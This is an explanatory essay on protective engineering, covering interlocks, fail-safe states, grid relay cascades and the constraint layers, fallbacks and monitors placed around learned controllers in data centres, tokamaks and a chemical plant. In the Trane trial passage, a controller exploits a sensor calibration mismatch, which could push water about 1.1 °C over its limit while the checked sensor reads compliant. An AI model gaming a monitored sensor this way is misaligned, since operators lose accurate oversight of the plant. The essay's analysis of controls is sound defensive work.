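At the University of Chicago, the fuses and breakers on physicist Frank Borger's Therac-20 tripped whenever new students started using it, sometimes three times a week. Borger found that unusual editing sequences caused this by triggering the same software fault as in the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner call the fault just a nuisance on the Therac-20, because independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on.

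These accidents come unusually close to a controlled comparison because the same fault occurred in two machines. It blew fuses in the one with hardware interlocks and killed patients in the one without them. The interlocks had also hidden the fault. The code seemed safe to reuse because it had never hurt anyone on the older machine, but the hardware was partly responsible for that record. An operator who puts a learned controller behind hardware protections should therefore investigate every blown fuse and lifted valve as a possible controller error.

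AECL repaired its Therac-25 radiation therapy machines one suspected cause at a time. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a microswitch, modified the machines and claimed a safety improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim to explain why they had not suspected an overdose there. Canadian regulators asked for more hardware interlocks in November 1985, but the recall that added hardware safeguards did not come until 1987, after a sixth overdose. Leveson and Turner warn against blaming any accident on one bug, since complex software will always contain another. Engineers could have designed a turntable interlock without anticipating the particular bug.

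### Where physical devices fall short

Each device responds to one quantity in one place. The relief valve on a chiller keeps the chiller from bursting, but it doesn't measure the temperature in the data hall.

A relief valve's size also depends on which failures the engineer expected. In a worked example from LANL, the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, a failure could send 27.44 cubic feet of gas a minute into a system rated for 50 pounds per square inch. The chosen valve passes about 53 cubic feet a minute at that pressure, nearly twice the capacity needed. If an engineer sized a valve for one feed pump and a learned controller later runs two to increase output, the valve may open at the right pressure, but the pressure may still keep rising. An operator who gives a new controller more freedom should recalculate the size of every relief valve it could affect.

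Corrosion can hold a relief valve shut, and a closed maintenance valve beneath it cuts it off from the vessel. People can also disable a device on purpose, sometimes to test it. At Salem Unit 2, on 9 November 1991, an operator was holding a lever that disabled the turbine's mechanical overspeed trip and 12 other trip signals, so that a routine test wouldn't shut the plant down. Three electrically operated valves were supposed to protect the turbine during the test. All three were stuck when a brief drop in oil pressure led to a shutdown, and the turbine reached 160% of normal speed. Metal fragments tore through its casing, and hydrogen exploded and burned. Nobody was hurt, but the plant was out of service for six months.

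Ornstein found clear warnings. At Salem Unit 1, sludge and debris had jammed two such valves a year earlier. In October 1991, a test at Unit 2 revealed a problem with the same type of valve, and staff restarted the turbine without properly resolving it. The manufacturer had estimated the chance of the turbine throwing out fragments at between one in a million and one in ten million per year, while Ornstein's estimate from operating experience was about one in a thousand. A single event can't establish the rate precisely, but an error that large in the manufacturer's figure is unlikely to be explained by bad luck.

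Physical devices can also act too late. The Therac-25 had an interlock that cut off the beam, but it took about 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had received the overdose. Physical devices also have crude thresholds, so a controller can operate just below the level that trips them. A 10-amp fuse may carry 11 amps for hours, long enough to wear out equipment it was meant to protect.

### Physical limits for computers

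Many harms in computing involve no change in pressure or current that a device could act on. Deleting a customer database draws about as much power as copying it, so a fuse cannot prevent the deletion. Hardware can, however, remove an ability altogether, such as writing to a chip or receiving commands. The table applies the test from the start of this section to the usual candidates.

| Purpose | Passes the test | Looks similar but is software |
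|---|---|---|
| Prevent changes to stored data | A switch that breaks the wire a memory chip needs for writing | The sliding lock on an SD card |
| Let data flow one way only | An optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other | A firewall rule that blocks incoming traffic |
| Cut power to servers | A breaker that a person opens by hand | A power strip switched over the network |
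| Keep a copy until a set date | A backup tape on a shelf | Storage that refuses deletions before the date |

**Write protection** suits data that rarely change, such as a server's start-up code. An SD card accepts new data even when its lock switch is on. The card reader detects the switch's position, and software on the computer is supposed to block writes when the card is locked.

A **one-way link** can send a data hall's temperatures to an agent elsewhere and carry nothing back. This prevents remote commands over the link, but the agent can then only advise a person, who has to enter the new setpoint. An operator who wants the agent to control the chillers can't use a one-way link on the command path. The link also doesn't check the data, so it can transmit false readings.

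A **manual breaker** cuts power to the servers only if it is between them and the backup batteries, since otherwise the batteries keep them running. A server's power button is no substitute, because it usually works through firmware. A company that rents its servers from a cloud provider has no breaker to pull. If the agent runs in a different building from the machines it manages, cutting power to those machines stops the customers' service but not the agent.

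**Storage with a retention date** is a software control. It works only if its clock is right and nobody can wipe the disks from the layer beneath. It can still be the best option for a cloud operator, provided that another organisation runs it and the agent holds no credentials there, because the agent would then have to break into that organisation to remove the protection. A tape on a shelf is out of reach of any command, but its data is only as recent as the last time someone carried it there. If an agent had been corrupting the data for a month, the newest tapes would hold the corrupted version.

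## When stopping is not safe

Most of the devices described so far protect a plant by stopping something. A fuse cuts the current, a trip closes the feed valves, and control rods end a chain reaction. Stopping is enough only if the plant has a **safe state**, a condition in which it will do no harm without active control. This differs from a safe set, where a plant stays within its limits only while a suitable controller keeps acting. The vehicle 8 metres from the wall is in the safe set at 3 metres per second, but in a safe state only once it has parked.

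### Plants that cannot simply stop

A metal press is in a safe state once it has stopped and something supports its ram. Many chemical reactors also have a safe state, but reaching it takes several steps, such as closing the feeds, cooling the contents and releasing the pressure. A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, because the radioactive products of fission keep giving off heat. This heat is about 6% of full power at first and still more than 1% an hour later. In a reactor that produces 1,400 megawatts of heat, 1% can boil away over 20 tonnes of water an hour. An airliner has no safe state until it lands. A power grid that has shut down is stable, but the hospitals and water pumps that depend on it are not safe.

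Engineers have three terms for what a design does after a fault. A **fail-safe** design goes to the safe state, like the emergency stop whose spring opens the contactor when the power fails. A **fail-operational** design keeps operating, as the A330's flight computers do when they reject one faulty airspeed reading and continue with the other two. A **fail-static** design keeps its last good settings. The chiller in the data hall is fail-static if, when the learned controller crashes, it holds the last water temperature setpoint it received.

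Fail-static designs give only temporary protection. A setpoint of 22 °C chosen on a cool night may be too warm by the next afternoon, so the last setting needs an expiry time, after which the hall should switch to full cooling. Fail-safe designs have a less obvious weakness, because a position that is safe against one hazard can be dangerous for another.

### The valves at Fukushima Unit 1

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi had an emergency cooling system, the isolation condenser, that needed no pumps. Steam from the reactor passed through pipes in a tank of water, condensed and flowed back. Each of the system's two loops had four motor-driven valves. A broken pipe would have let radioactive steam escape, so a detection circuit closed the valves if pressure readings indicated a break. The circuit ran on direct current and also closed the valves if it lost that current. *Accident response at TEPCO's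 Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the official inquiry's interim report, calls this the "failsafe function".

TEPCO, the plant's owner, reports that the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake on 11 March 2011. The tsunami then flooded the electrical equipment. According to the inquiry, the detection circuit probably lost power while the valve motors still had it, so the valves began to close although no pipe had broken. They would have stayed open if the motors had lost power first. One valve that the operators had left open was later found fully closed. Closing took 20 to 30 seconds, and the four valves inside the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, stopped partway, possibly because their own power failed while they were moving.

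The operators had been opening and closing another valve by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too fast, and it was probably shut when the power failed. They opened it for a few minutes that evening and again at about 21:30. But the water tank for that loop was still 65% full in October, compared with the usual 80%, so it had absorbed little heat. The inquiry suggests the partly closed inner valves let too little steam through. The Science Council of Japan (2017) also concluded that the valves had almost completely closed and that the condenser did not work from then on.

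Nobody at the plant realised that a loss of power would close the valves. The indicator lamps were dark, and the emergency procedures assumed that instruments would work. At about 17:15, staff calculated from the falling water level that the top of the fuel would be exposed within an hour. The inquiry says they could then easily have known that the condenser was not cooling the reactor adequately.

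Closing the valves was the right response to a broken pipe. But the circuit could not distinguish a broken pipe from a power failure, which was when the plant most needed a cooling system that worked without pumps. A designer choosing a fail-safe position therefore has to consider what else will have failed when the device moves to it.

### Relays that spread a blackout

Protecting one piece of equipment can also endanger the system around it. A common type of protective relay on transmission lines divides the voltage by the current to get the apparent impedance, *Z*. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so *Z* falls, and the relay disconnects the line if *Z* stays low enough for a set time. Heavy demand can have the same effect. If the voltage drops to 80% of normal and the current doubles, *Z* falls to 40% of its usual value without any short circuit.

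The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how a protective relay disconnected an overloaded line in Ohio. Several lines had already failed that afternoon, and the Sammis-Star line was carrying more than its emergency rating at low voltage. At 16:05:57 its relay disconnected it because the relay's farthest-reaching setting, zone 3, treated the overload as a fault. Zone 3 was meant as a backup for faults well beyond the end of the line. The Task Force says the relay "operated as it was designed to do".

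The power that Sammis-Star had carried moved to other lines, overloaded them and caused more relays to trip. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people.

The relays should still have operated, because they protected lines and generators from damage that could have taken far longer to repair. Disconnections also separated some healthy areas from the unstable ones, and most of New England kept its power. But the zone 3 relays sped up the cascade and left grid operators less time to understand it. The Task Force's modelling suggests that automatically disconnecting some customers in north-east Ohio when the voltage fell might have reduced or prevented the later overloads. That would have required a device that responded to the region's voltage, whereas the relays protected individual lines.

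### Data centres that leave the grid together

On 10 July 2024, a similar mistake occurred on the customers' side, at data centres in the territory of the Virginia utility Dominion. The January 2025 *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, traces the event to a failed lightning arrester on a transmission line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Protection equipment cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but the local voltage briefly fell to 25–40% of normal each time.

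Data centres have batteries that can carry them through such dips. Many also count the dips and switch to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. They then stay on backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts.

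This rule makes sense for a single site, since repeated dips may be the start of a longer outage. It works badly when many neighbouring sites use it, because they all count the same dips and disconnect together. Losing so much demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage. In this case neither rose to a dangerous level, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that had been supporting it. Power Magazine notes that a data centre's own event log does not show any of this as a problem. A controller trained on such logs would therefore not learn to avoid it.

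A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and several other states, says that data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected after a line fault, even though the fault cleared normally. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. Total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such loss in PJM's history. Operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes.

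The US energy regulator, FERC, had ordered NERC six days earlier to write enforceable standards for large computing loads. PJM expects rules in 2027 on how much disturbance these sites must tolerate before they disconnect.

### High voltage in Spain and Portugal

In Virginia, the second group of disconnections was about a third of the size of the first, and the sequence then ended. In Spain on 28 April 2025, each successive group was larger than the one before. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), presented by the association of European grid operators, lists the three major losses of generation:

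| Time | Generation lost (MW) |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 |
| 12:33:17 | 928 |

The generators disconnected because the voltage was too high. They had been absorbing reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the generators that remained. By 12:33:21, the lines linking Spain with France and Morocco had also disconnected, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost power.

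The protection settings left little or no margin between the network's voltage limit and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators were already allowed to switch off at 435 or 440. The panel also found that many protection settings did not meet the applicable requirements or the needs of the grid. According to Enlit, many inverters in small solar installations also tripped on high voltage, which can happen even when the transmission network is within its limits.

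Spain and Portugal had another automatic safeguard, which disconnects customers when there is too little generation. It activated but could not stop the blackout. The panel attributes this to the high voltage. Disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Spain also had shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but operators connected them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in service at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

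The panel found no single cause. Conventional power stations did not control the voltage effectively, and many renewable generators did not respond to voltage at all. Better trip settings alone might not have prevented the blackout. But an engineer can check whether any proposed trip will push neighbouring equipment towards its own trip point. If it will, the sites need wider margins or different delays so that they don't all disconnect at the same time.

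### Missed trips and needless trips

Wider margins and longer delays reduce needless trips but make it more likely that a trip will come too late. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* defines a spurious trip as one that occurs without the process demand it was designed for. The paper notes that IEC 61508 classes such events as safe failures because they normally leave the equipment in its safe state. That reasoning fails for a plant that has no safe state. The paper's example is an airbag that inflates while someone is driving.

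Engineers can reduce both kinds of error by using several sensors and letting them vote. Suppose a sensor in a data hall has a 1% chance of missing real overheating, and a false alarm once every ten years that takes three days to repair. If the sensors fail independently, the common arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Chance of a missed trip | Needless trips |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 in 100 | once in 10 years |
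| Two sensors, either can trip | 1 in 10,000 | once in 5 years |
| Two sensors, both must agree | about 1 in 50 | about once in 6,000 years |
| Three sensors, two must agree | about 1 in 3,400 | about once in 2,000 years |

With three sensors, the system misses a trip only if at least two of them miss it. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is roughly 3 × 0.01², or 0.0003. A needless trip occurs when any of the three sensors gives a false alarm and either of the other two does the same before the first is repaired. If each sensor gives λ false alarms a year and a repair takes τ years, the rate of needless trips is 3λ × 2λτ = 6λ²τ, or about 0.0005 a year.

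Voting helps much less if the sensors fail together, as they did on the Lufthansa flight. If 5% of false alarms come from a shared cause, such as an electrical disturbance, the three-sensor arrangement trips needlessly about once in 180 years instead of once in 2,000.

Needless trips also affect how people treat the device. A hall with 40 server racks, each with its own single-sensor trip, would have four needless trips a year. If real overheating occurs once in 20 years, staff will deal with 80 needless trips for every real one, and every trip will interrupt a customer's service. Lundteigen and Rausand list loss of confidence in the safety system among the consequences of needless trips. Staff who no longer trust a trip may bypass it, intending to restore it once the sensor is fixed.

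Even a short bypass outweighs the benefit of voting among sensors. If staff disable the three-sensor trip for one week a year, its chance of missing a demand rises from 0.0003 to about 0.02, which is higher than that of a single sensor that staff never bypass. A bypass should therefore expire automatically unless someone makes a new decision to renew it.

IEC 61511 requires engineers to specify a rate of needless trips for each safety function. But Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, observes that engineers are often preoccupied with missed trips and unfamiliar with the rate of needless ones. Neglecting needless trips is a safety mistake as well as a commercial one when people depend on the plant continuously.

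### When an AI system controls such a plant

If an AI controller runs a plant that can't safely stop, the safety plan needs a way to switch the controller off and something else to run the plant.

On a power grid, keeping the last settings works only briefly. Suppose an AI system tells generators how much to produce and fails while demand of 100,000 megawatts is rising by 3% an hour. If nothing adjusts the generators, they will be 500 megawatts short after ten minutes. The fallback has to keep matching supply to demand, and it should not need the AI system's forecasts or communication links. An optimiser that saves money by running lines closer to their limits may leave too little margin for a simpler controller to take over.

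A data hall can fall back on full cooling. If that fails, the operator can shut down the servers, which, unlike nuclear fuel, stop producing heat when the power goes off. But a company that uses the same controller in fifty data centres should check that they won't all shut down or switch to backup power in response to the same signal, because the effect on the grid would be like one very large customer disconnecting.

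For a cloud service, the natural fallback is fail-static, which means blocking further changes and leaving the existing servers running. This works if the service can tolerate being left at any intermediate step. If an agent stops after taking three of nine servers out of use, the other six must carry all the traffic, possibly for hours. If it stops halfway through moving a database, customers may be left writing to two different copies. The operator can require each change to be small and reversible, or make temporary changes expire unless the agent renews them, though expiry could return a faulty server to use.

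Any fallback needs regular practice runs, which should recreate the conditions that would make it necessary. A test should cut the control power or the network connection as well as having the AI system hand over control. If the handover goes smoothly and every instrument works, the test would miss the kind of problem that surprised the staff at Fukushima. For the grid, T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the European investigation recommends regular tests of black start, the procedure for restarting power stations without outside electricity.

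A human operator is a poor choice for the first response. In Spain, 24 seconds passed between the first major loss of generation and the separation from France and Morocco. There was more warning in 2003, but the fastest part of the cascade took about three minutes, and the Task Force says people cannot stop a cascade once it has started. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand will also be out of practice, as the Air France pilots were. PJM's operators did well in 2026 because the grid had absorbed the initial shock, so they had several minutes to act. An AI controller needs an automatic fallback that can give operators that much time.

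## Constraint layers around learned controllers in data centres, fusion and chemical plants

By 2018, Google was using a neural network with an automatic fallback to control the cooling of several data centres. Engineers have since used learned controllers to run the cooling of other buildings and the magnets of experimental fusion reactors. Some of these controllers had several checks between them and the equipment, while others relied mostly on their training.

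### Google's five-minute cycle

In 2016, Google's system only recommended actions, and its operators carried them out. The operators found this too laborious, so Google let the system act by itself. Gamble and Gao, in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
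2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discards actions that would break a safety constraint or whose effects it can't predict confidently. It then picks the action that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of constraints and carries it out.

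Google counts eight safety mechanisms, including the double check in steps 3 and 4 and the confidence estimate. The cloud software and the site stay in constant contact. The system monitors itself for broken constraints and switches automatically to a "neutral state" if it breaks one, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes to the equipment. The rule-based controls remain as a backup, and a human override takes priority over the AI's actions.

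The on-site check is valuable because a bug in the cloud software or a corrupted message could get past the first check without affecting the second. But operators wrote the first list of constraints, and if the same people wrote the second, both lists may omit the same limit. The two checks may also rely on the same sensors.

The system switches to the fallback automatically, but only after the AI has broken a constraint. The constraint therefore has to be stricter than the limit it protects, or the fallback will take over too late.

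Google also confined the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings. Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency still grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. They measured it against the data centres' past performance, so changes in weather or equipment may account for part of the gain. Google planned to widen the limits later. A good record inside narrow limits is weak evidence that wider ones are safe, because wider limits leave the network less room for error.

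According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted the company's earlier claim of a 40% cut in cooling energy from the 2016 system because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce it.

### The Trane trials

A much fuller account exists of a similar system, which DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane tested at two sites. One was a plant that cooled several university buildings. The other cooled a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a controller that chose 12 settings every five minutes, including water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Its algorithm works as follows:

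1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey every limit on the settings themselves.
2. Have ten neural networks predict, for each combination, the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the most extreme value that each limited sensor will reach.
3. Discard every combination for which μ + ασ > *u*. Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, *u* is the limit and α is 1.
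4. Usually, choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of cases, pick one partly at random and favour combinations that look promising but uncertain.

Suppose the chilled water must stay below 7.2 °C. If the networks predict a mean of 6.9 °C with a standard deviation of 0.2 °C, the sum of the two is 7.1 °C and the combination passes. If the standard deviation is 0.4 °C, the sum is 7.3 °C and the algorithm discards the combination. Step 4 amounts to about 14 small experiments a day on an occupied building, and each must pass this filter first.

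The controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on sensor readings. It could guarantee the limits on settings, because checking that a setpoint is at most 42 °F takes simple arithmetic and no knowledge of the building. Keeping the water below 45 °F for the next quarter of an hour also depends on the weather, the occupants and the condition of the chillers, which the controller can only predict. Any guarantee about sensor readings therefore holds only as far as those predictions are right.

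The margin ασ doesn't close this gap, because it measures how much the ten networks disagree, and networks that learned from the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Even if the errors were normally distributed and σ matched their true size, an action that only just passed would break the limit about one time in six.

An early version had a more basic fault. The old controller had rarely varied some settings, so the networks trained on its records learned to ignore those settings and predict from the state of the building alone. A filter built on such networks is useless because it predicts the same temperature for every action. The usual measure of prediction error was low, so it didn't reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. They used these tests to decide whether to deploy each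 new model, which was sensible because the networks were retrained every day.

The controller's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short for some decisions. To prevent wear, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before switching one off, the controller had to check that the others could cope for two hours. The team moved this decision from the networks to hand-written rules.

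### Conflicting limits and a fallback that broke them

Sometimes no combination of settings passed the filter, because some of the building managers' limits conflicted. The managers had never had to write those limits down so exactly.

In these cases, control returned automatically to the old rule-based controller, as it did if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount. Either company could also switch the AI off by hand. The switch back to the old controller was latched, so Trane had to turn AI control back on manually. The building management system also ran its own safety checks on each command and could change it before it reached the equipment.

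Luo and colleagues found that the AI obeyed the limits on sensor readings most of the time, at a rate comparable with the old controller's. Some limits were too tight, and the team worked with Trane to relax them. This was reasonable because the building had run acceptably outside those limits for years. But since the old controller also broke some of the limits, handing control back to it did not guarantee that the plant would return to them. The engineer should therefore test the fallback controller against the proposed limits before the AI goes live.

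The AI also learned to compensate for a calibration mismatch between two temperature sensors. The sensor inside one chiller read about 1.1 °C higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe. The limit of 7.2 °C applied to the main sensor, so the AI set the chiller to 8.3 °C, which brought the main sensor's reading to 7.2 °C. This saved energy and kept the water within the limit if the main sensor was accurate. If the chiller's sensor was the accurate one, the water was about 1.1 °C over the limit while the main sensor still showed 7.2 °C.

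Each trial lasted three months, with the AI and the old controller running on alternate days. The team compared hours with similar weather and demand, and found energy savings of 9% at one site and 13% at the other. This is better evidence than Google's comparison with the past. The team excluded the first two hours after each change of controller, which makes the energy comparison fairer but omits the period when a handover is most likely to cause trouble.

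The AI saved least on hot days with high demand, when the equipment ran near capacity and left it few choices. Mistakes are also most dangerous on those days, so an operator could leave the old controller in charge then and lose little of the benefit.

Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. This helps clarify whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count as confirmed without a public primary source. A check on the system's commands works the same way in either case.

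### Newer data centre controllers

The newer deployments have longer records, but some have fewer published safeguards. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned controller that ran in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The controller was trained entirely on past operating data. It set each cooling unit's fan speed and water valve directly, instead of sending setpoints to the unit's own controller.

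Its main temperature limit was in the training reward. For each sensor in the cold aisles, where servers draw in air, the network received a penalty proportional to

ln(1 + e<sup>*T* − 25</sup>),

where *T* is the temperature in °C. The penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 1.31 at 26 °C. It rises smoothly through the limit, so a large enough energy saving could in principle outweigh a small violation. The account of the deployed system includes no separate check on the commands and no rule for automatic fallback.

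The controller ran for more than 2,000 hours and improved the cooling units' efficiency by 14 to 21%. Zhan and colleagues report no violations, but if violations occurred at random, a record of that length would still be consistent with up to about 13 a year, at 95% confidence. The data centre's operator first let the network run only four cooling units in a room, then six, then all ten or eleven. In the early stages, the old controllers still ran the other units and could have compensated for a mistake. The record for full control is much shorter, and the two full-control runs in the main results lasted 24 and 55 hours.

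This gradual approach was a safeguard, probably the most important one in the trial. It limited how much cooling a bad command could remove, and it needed no model of the room. An operator could keep this protection permanently by leaving a few units under the old controllers, but would give up some of the savings.

The system also smoothed its control by averaging each command with the previous four. Commands came every five minutes, so if the controller suddenly raised a fan from 40% to 90%, the averaged command would be 50% at first and reach 90% only after 20 minutes. As with a rate limit on water temperature, smoothing only the reductions in cooling would be safer.

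Zhan and colleagues compared several controllers on a small test rig with 22 servers, under a stricter limit of 22 °C. Their own controller kept the temperature within the limit throughout the six-hour tests. Two other learning methods used less energy but controlled temperature poorly. With no constraint layer outside the network, safety depended on the training method the engineers chose.

In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, a study of a campus cooling plant in Australia, Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) also put most of the limits in the reward. They calculated savings of 28% over two months compared with the existing rules. Their controller ran chillers below the minimum load more often than those rules did, for short periods when demand was low. They don't describe live control of the plant, so these violations did no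 damage, but a simple command limit could prevent violations of this kind.

The research reviewed in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) supports this. A method that corrected the network's actions after it chose them, combined with training on examples, led to far fewer temperature violations than putting penalties in the reward. The review also concludes that evidence from real deployments has fallen behind the development of new algorithms.

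### Meta's fleet and the halls built for AI

In a pilot that began in 2021, Meta's network set only the amount of air that the supply fans deliver, while the limits on temperature and humidity stayed fixed. Meta (2024) reports that the pilot cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and that temperatures "never went out of spec".

Meta trained the network in a simulator, which avoided experiments on a live data centre but made the result depend on the simulator's accuracy. In a test on 24 dates, Meta (2022) found an average error of 1.3 °F (about 0.7 °C) in supply air temperature. Errors on critical days may be larger than the average, so an engineer would need to know the worst error before choosing a safety margin.

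The approach has since spread to Meta's air-cooled data centres, according to Meta (2026). The company has published the savings from the pilot, but not the number of violations or handbacks across the fleet.

Most of Meta's newest halls for AI use liquid cooling, with coolant running through the server hardware. Results from air-cooled halls may not apply there. The chips produce more heat in less space, so they may overheat sooner if the coolant flow drops, and a five-minute control cycle could be too slow to correct a mistake. An operator should first measure how long the servers can run without coolant. If that time is shorter than one control cycle, the protection has to act without waiting for the network.

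### Coils in a Swiss tokamak

Controllers in fusion experiments have far less time to act. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, an electrically charged gas, away from the walls. Several separate controllers normally maintain the plasma's position, current and shape. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) replaced these controllers with one neural network on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second.

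A conventional controller started each experiment and handed over to the network at a set time, which was 0.087 seconds into the first test. In that test, the network's errors averaged about 0.6 kiloamperes for the plasma current and about 0.8 centimetres for the position of the plasma's edge. The team had aimed to keep these errors within 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres.

Most of the published limits applied during training. When the simulated plasma broke a limit, such as the maximum current in a coil, the simulation stopped and the network lost reward. The team also stopped the simulation when the plasma entered conditions that the simulator modelled badly, so that the network would learn to avoid them. This training makes a controller less likely to do harm, but it doesn't prevent the finished network from commanding too high a current on the real machine.

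The paper's main text describes no filter on the voltages and no monitor that could return control to the conventional controller. Tokamaks generally have a separate machine protection system that shuts down the coils' power supplies before the currents or forces do damage. The shutdown protects the equipment but ends the plasma, which for a research machine like TCV means losing little more than one short experiment.

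A fallback that saved the plasma would be much harder to build. In one experiment, the network held a tall, narrow plasma with an instability growth rate of 1.4 kilohertz. Without correction, a small vertical movement would grow tenfold in about 1.6 milliseconds, or 16 of the network's control steps. A fallback would have to detect the problem and take over within that time, which is too short for a human operator to react.

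The single network also removed the calculation of the plasma's shape, which a monitor would need. Conventional systems calculate the shape from magnetic measurements during the experiment. The network works straight from the measurements, and Degrave and colleagues count this as an advantage. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) takes the same approach for a larger American tokamak. But a monitor can't tell whether the plasma is too close to the wall unless something calculates where its edge is, so engineers who take this calculation out of the control loop should keep it running for the monitor.

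### Heating on DIII-D and later fusion work

In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) gave a network a less direct role in controlling the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. A tearing instability breaks up the magnetic structure that confines the plasma and can end the experiment abruptly. To avoid it, the network adjusted the total power of the heating beams and one feature of the plasma's shape. The tokamak's plasma control system then worked out the commands for individual beams and coils.

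This is the setpoint design again, and it gives engineers a natural place to enforce the limits of each beam and coil. But checking those limits doesn't reveal whether the requested combination of power and shape will cause tearing. Seo and colleagues used a second learned model to estimate this risk and trained the controller to keep the estimate below a threshold. If the second model is wrong about some kind of plasma, the controller will steer the plasma into danger while the estimated risk stays low. Machine protection still acts, but only when the plasma is already being lost.

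Later work has mostly made the controllers more accurate. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) reports up to 65% better shape accuracy in simulation and at least three times faster training. It also reports new experiments on TCV. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes precise control of the plasma's shape on the same machine, but leaves routine use to future work.

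Research on how to end an experiment may be more relevant to safety. Larger machines store much more energy in the plasma, and losing it suddenly can damage them, so cutting the power is a poor fallback. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) uses machine learning to plan a controlled shutdown of the plasma. Engineers can inspect a plan like this before the experiment starts, but they can't inspect in advance the decisions of a network that makes 10,000 of them a second.

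### A distillation column in Japan

There is less public evidence from chemical plants. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has announced that a learned controller operated valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan. The column separates liquids by boiling point. The company says operators had previously worked these valves by hand, so manual operation is the obvious fallback, as long as the operators stay in practice.

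The trips and relief valves around such a column can stay in place, but the learned controller may trigger them more often, like the reactor controller that worked at its limit. The most useful figure would be how many times the column's trips activated in the year before the change and in the year after.

Su and colleagues also list deployments on gas turbines and in four coal-fired power stations. The same comparison would be worth making at these plants, since they already keep records of their trips.

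### The cases compared

| System | What the network could command | What checked its commands | Fallback | Violations | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Checks in the cloud and on site | Rule-based controls | No figures | Google and DeepMind |
| Trane trials | 12 cooling settings | Limits on settings, predicted readings, checks by the building system | Old rule-based controller | About as frequent as under the old controller | DeepMind, Google and Trane |
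| Meta data centres | Supply airflow | No separate check described | No automatic fallback described | None reported in the pilot | Meta |
| Chinese data centre | Fan speeds and valves | No separate check described | No automatic fallback described | None reported in over 2,000 hours | The developers |
| TCV | Voltages of 19 coils | No filter described in the main text | None described after the handover | No count | DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center |
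| DIII-D | Beam power and plasma shape | Plasma control system | Unclear | No count | The developers |
| Japanese chemical plant | Valves on a distillation column | Unclear | Probably manual operation | No independent figures | Yokogawa |

Almost all of this evidence comes from the people who built the controllers or the companies that use them. It may still be accurate, and Luo and colleagues are open about what went wrong. The Chinese and fusion results were also peer reviewed, but reviewers see the paper but not the plant's logs. Developers have little reason to publish failed trials, such as one stopped after a week because the hall overheated. There is also no equivalent of the air accident investigators who established why the protection on Qantas 72 pushed the nose down.

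The biggest omission is how often the outer layers had to act. "No violations" could mean that the network behaved well or that a filter repeatedly rejected its commands. A prospective buyer should ask for a log of rejected commands and handbacks, with the weather and server load at the time. If the seller has none, the buyer should collect one while the network only makes recommendations, as Google's did in 2016.

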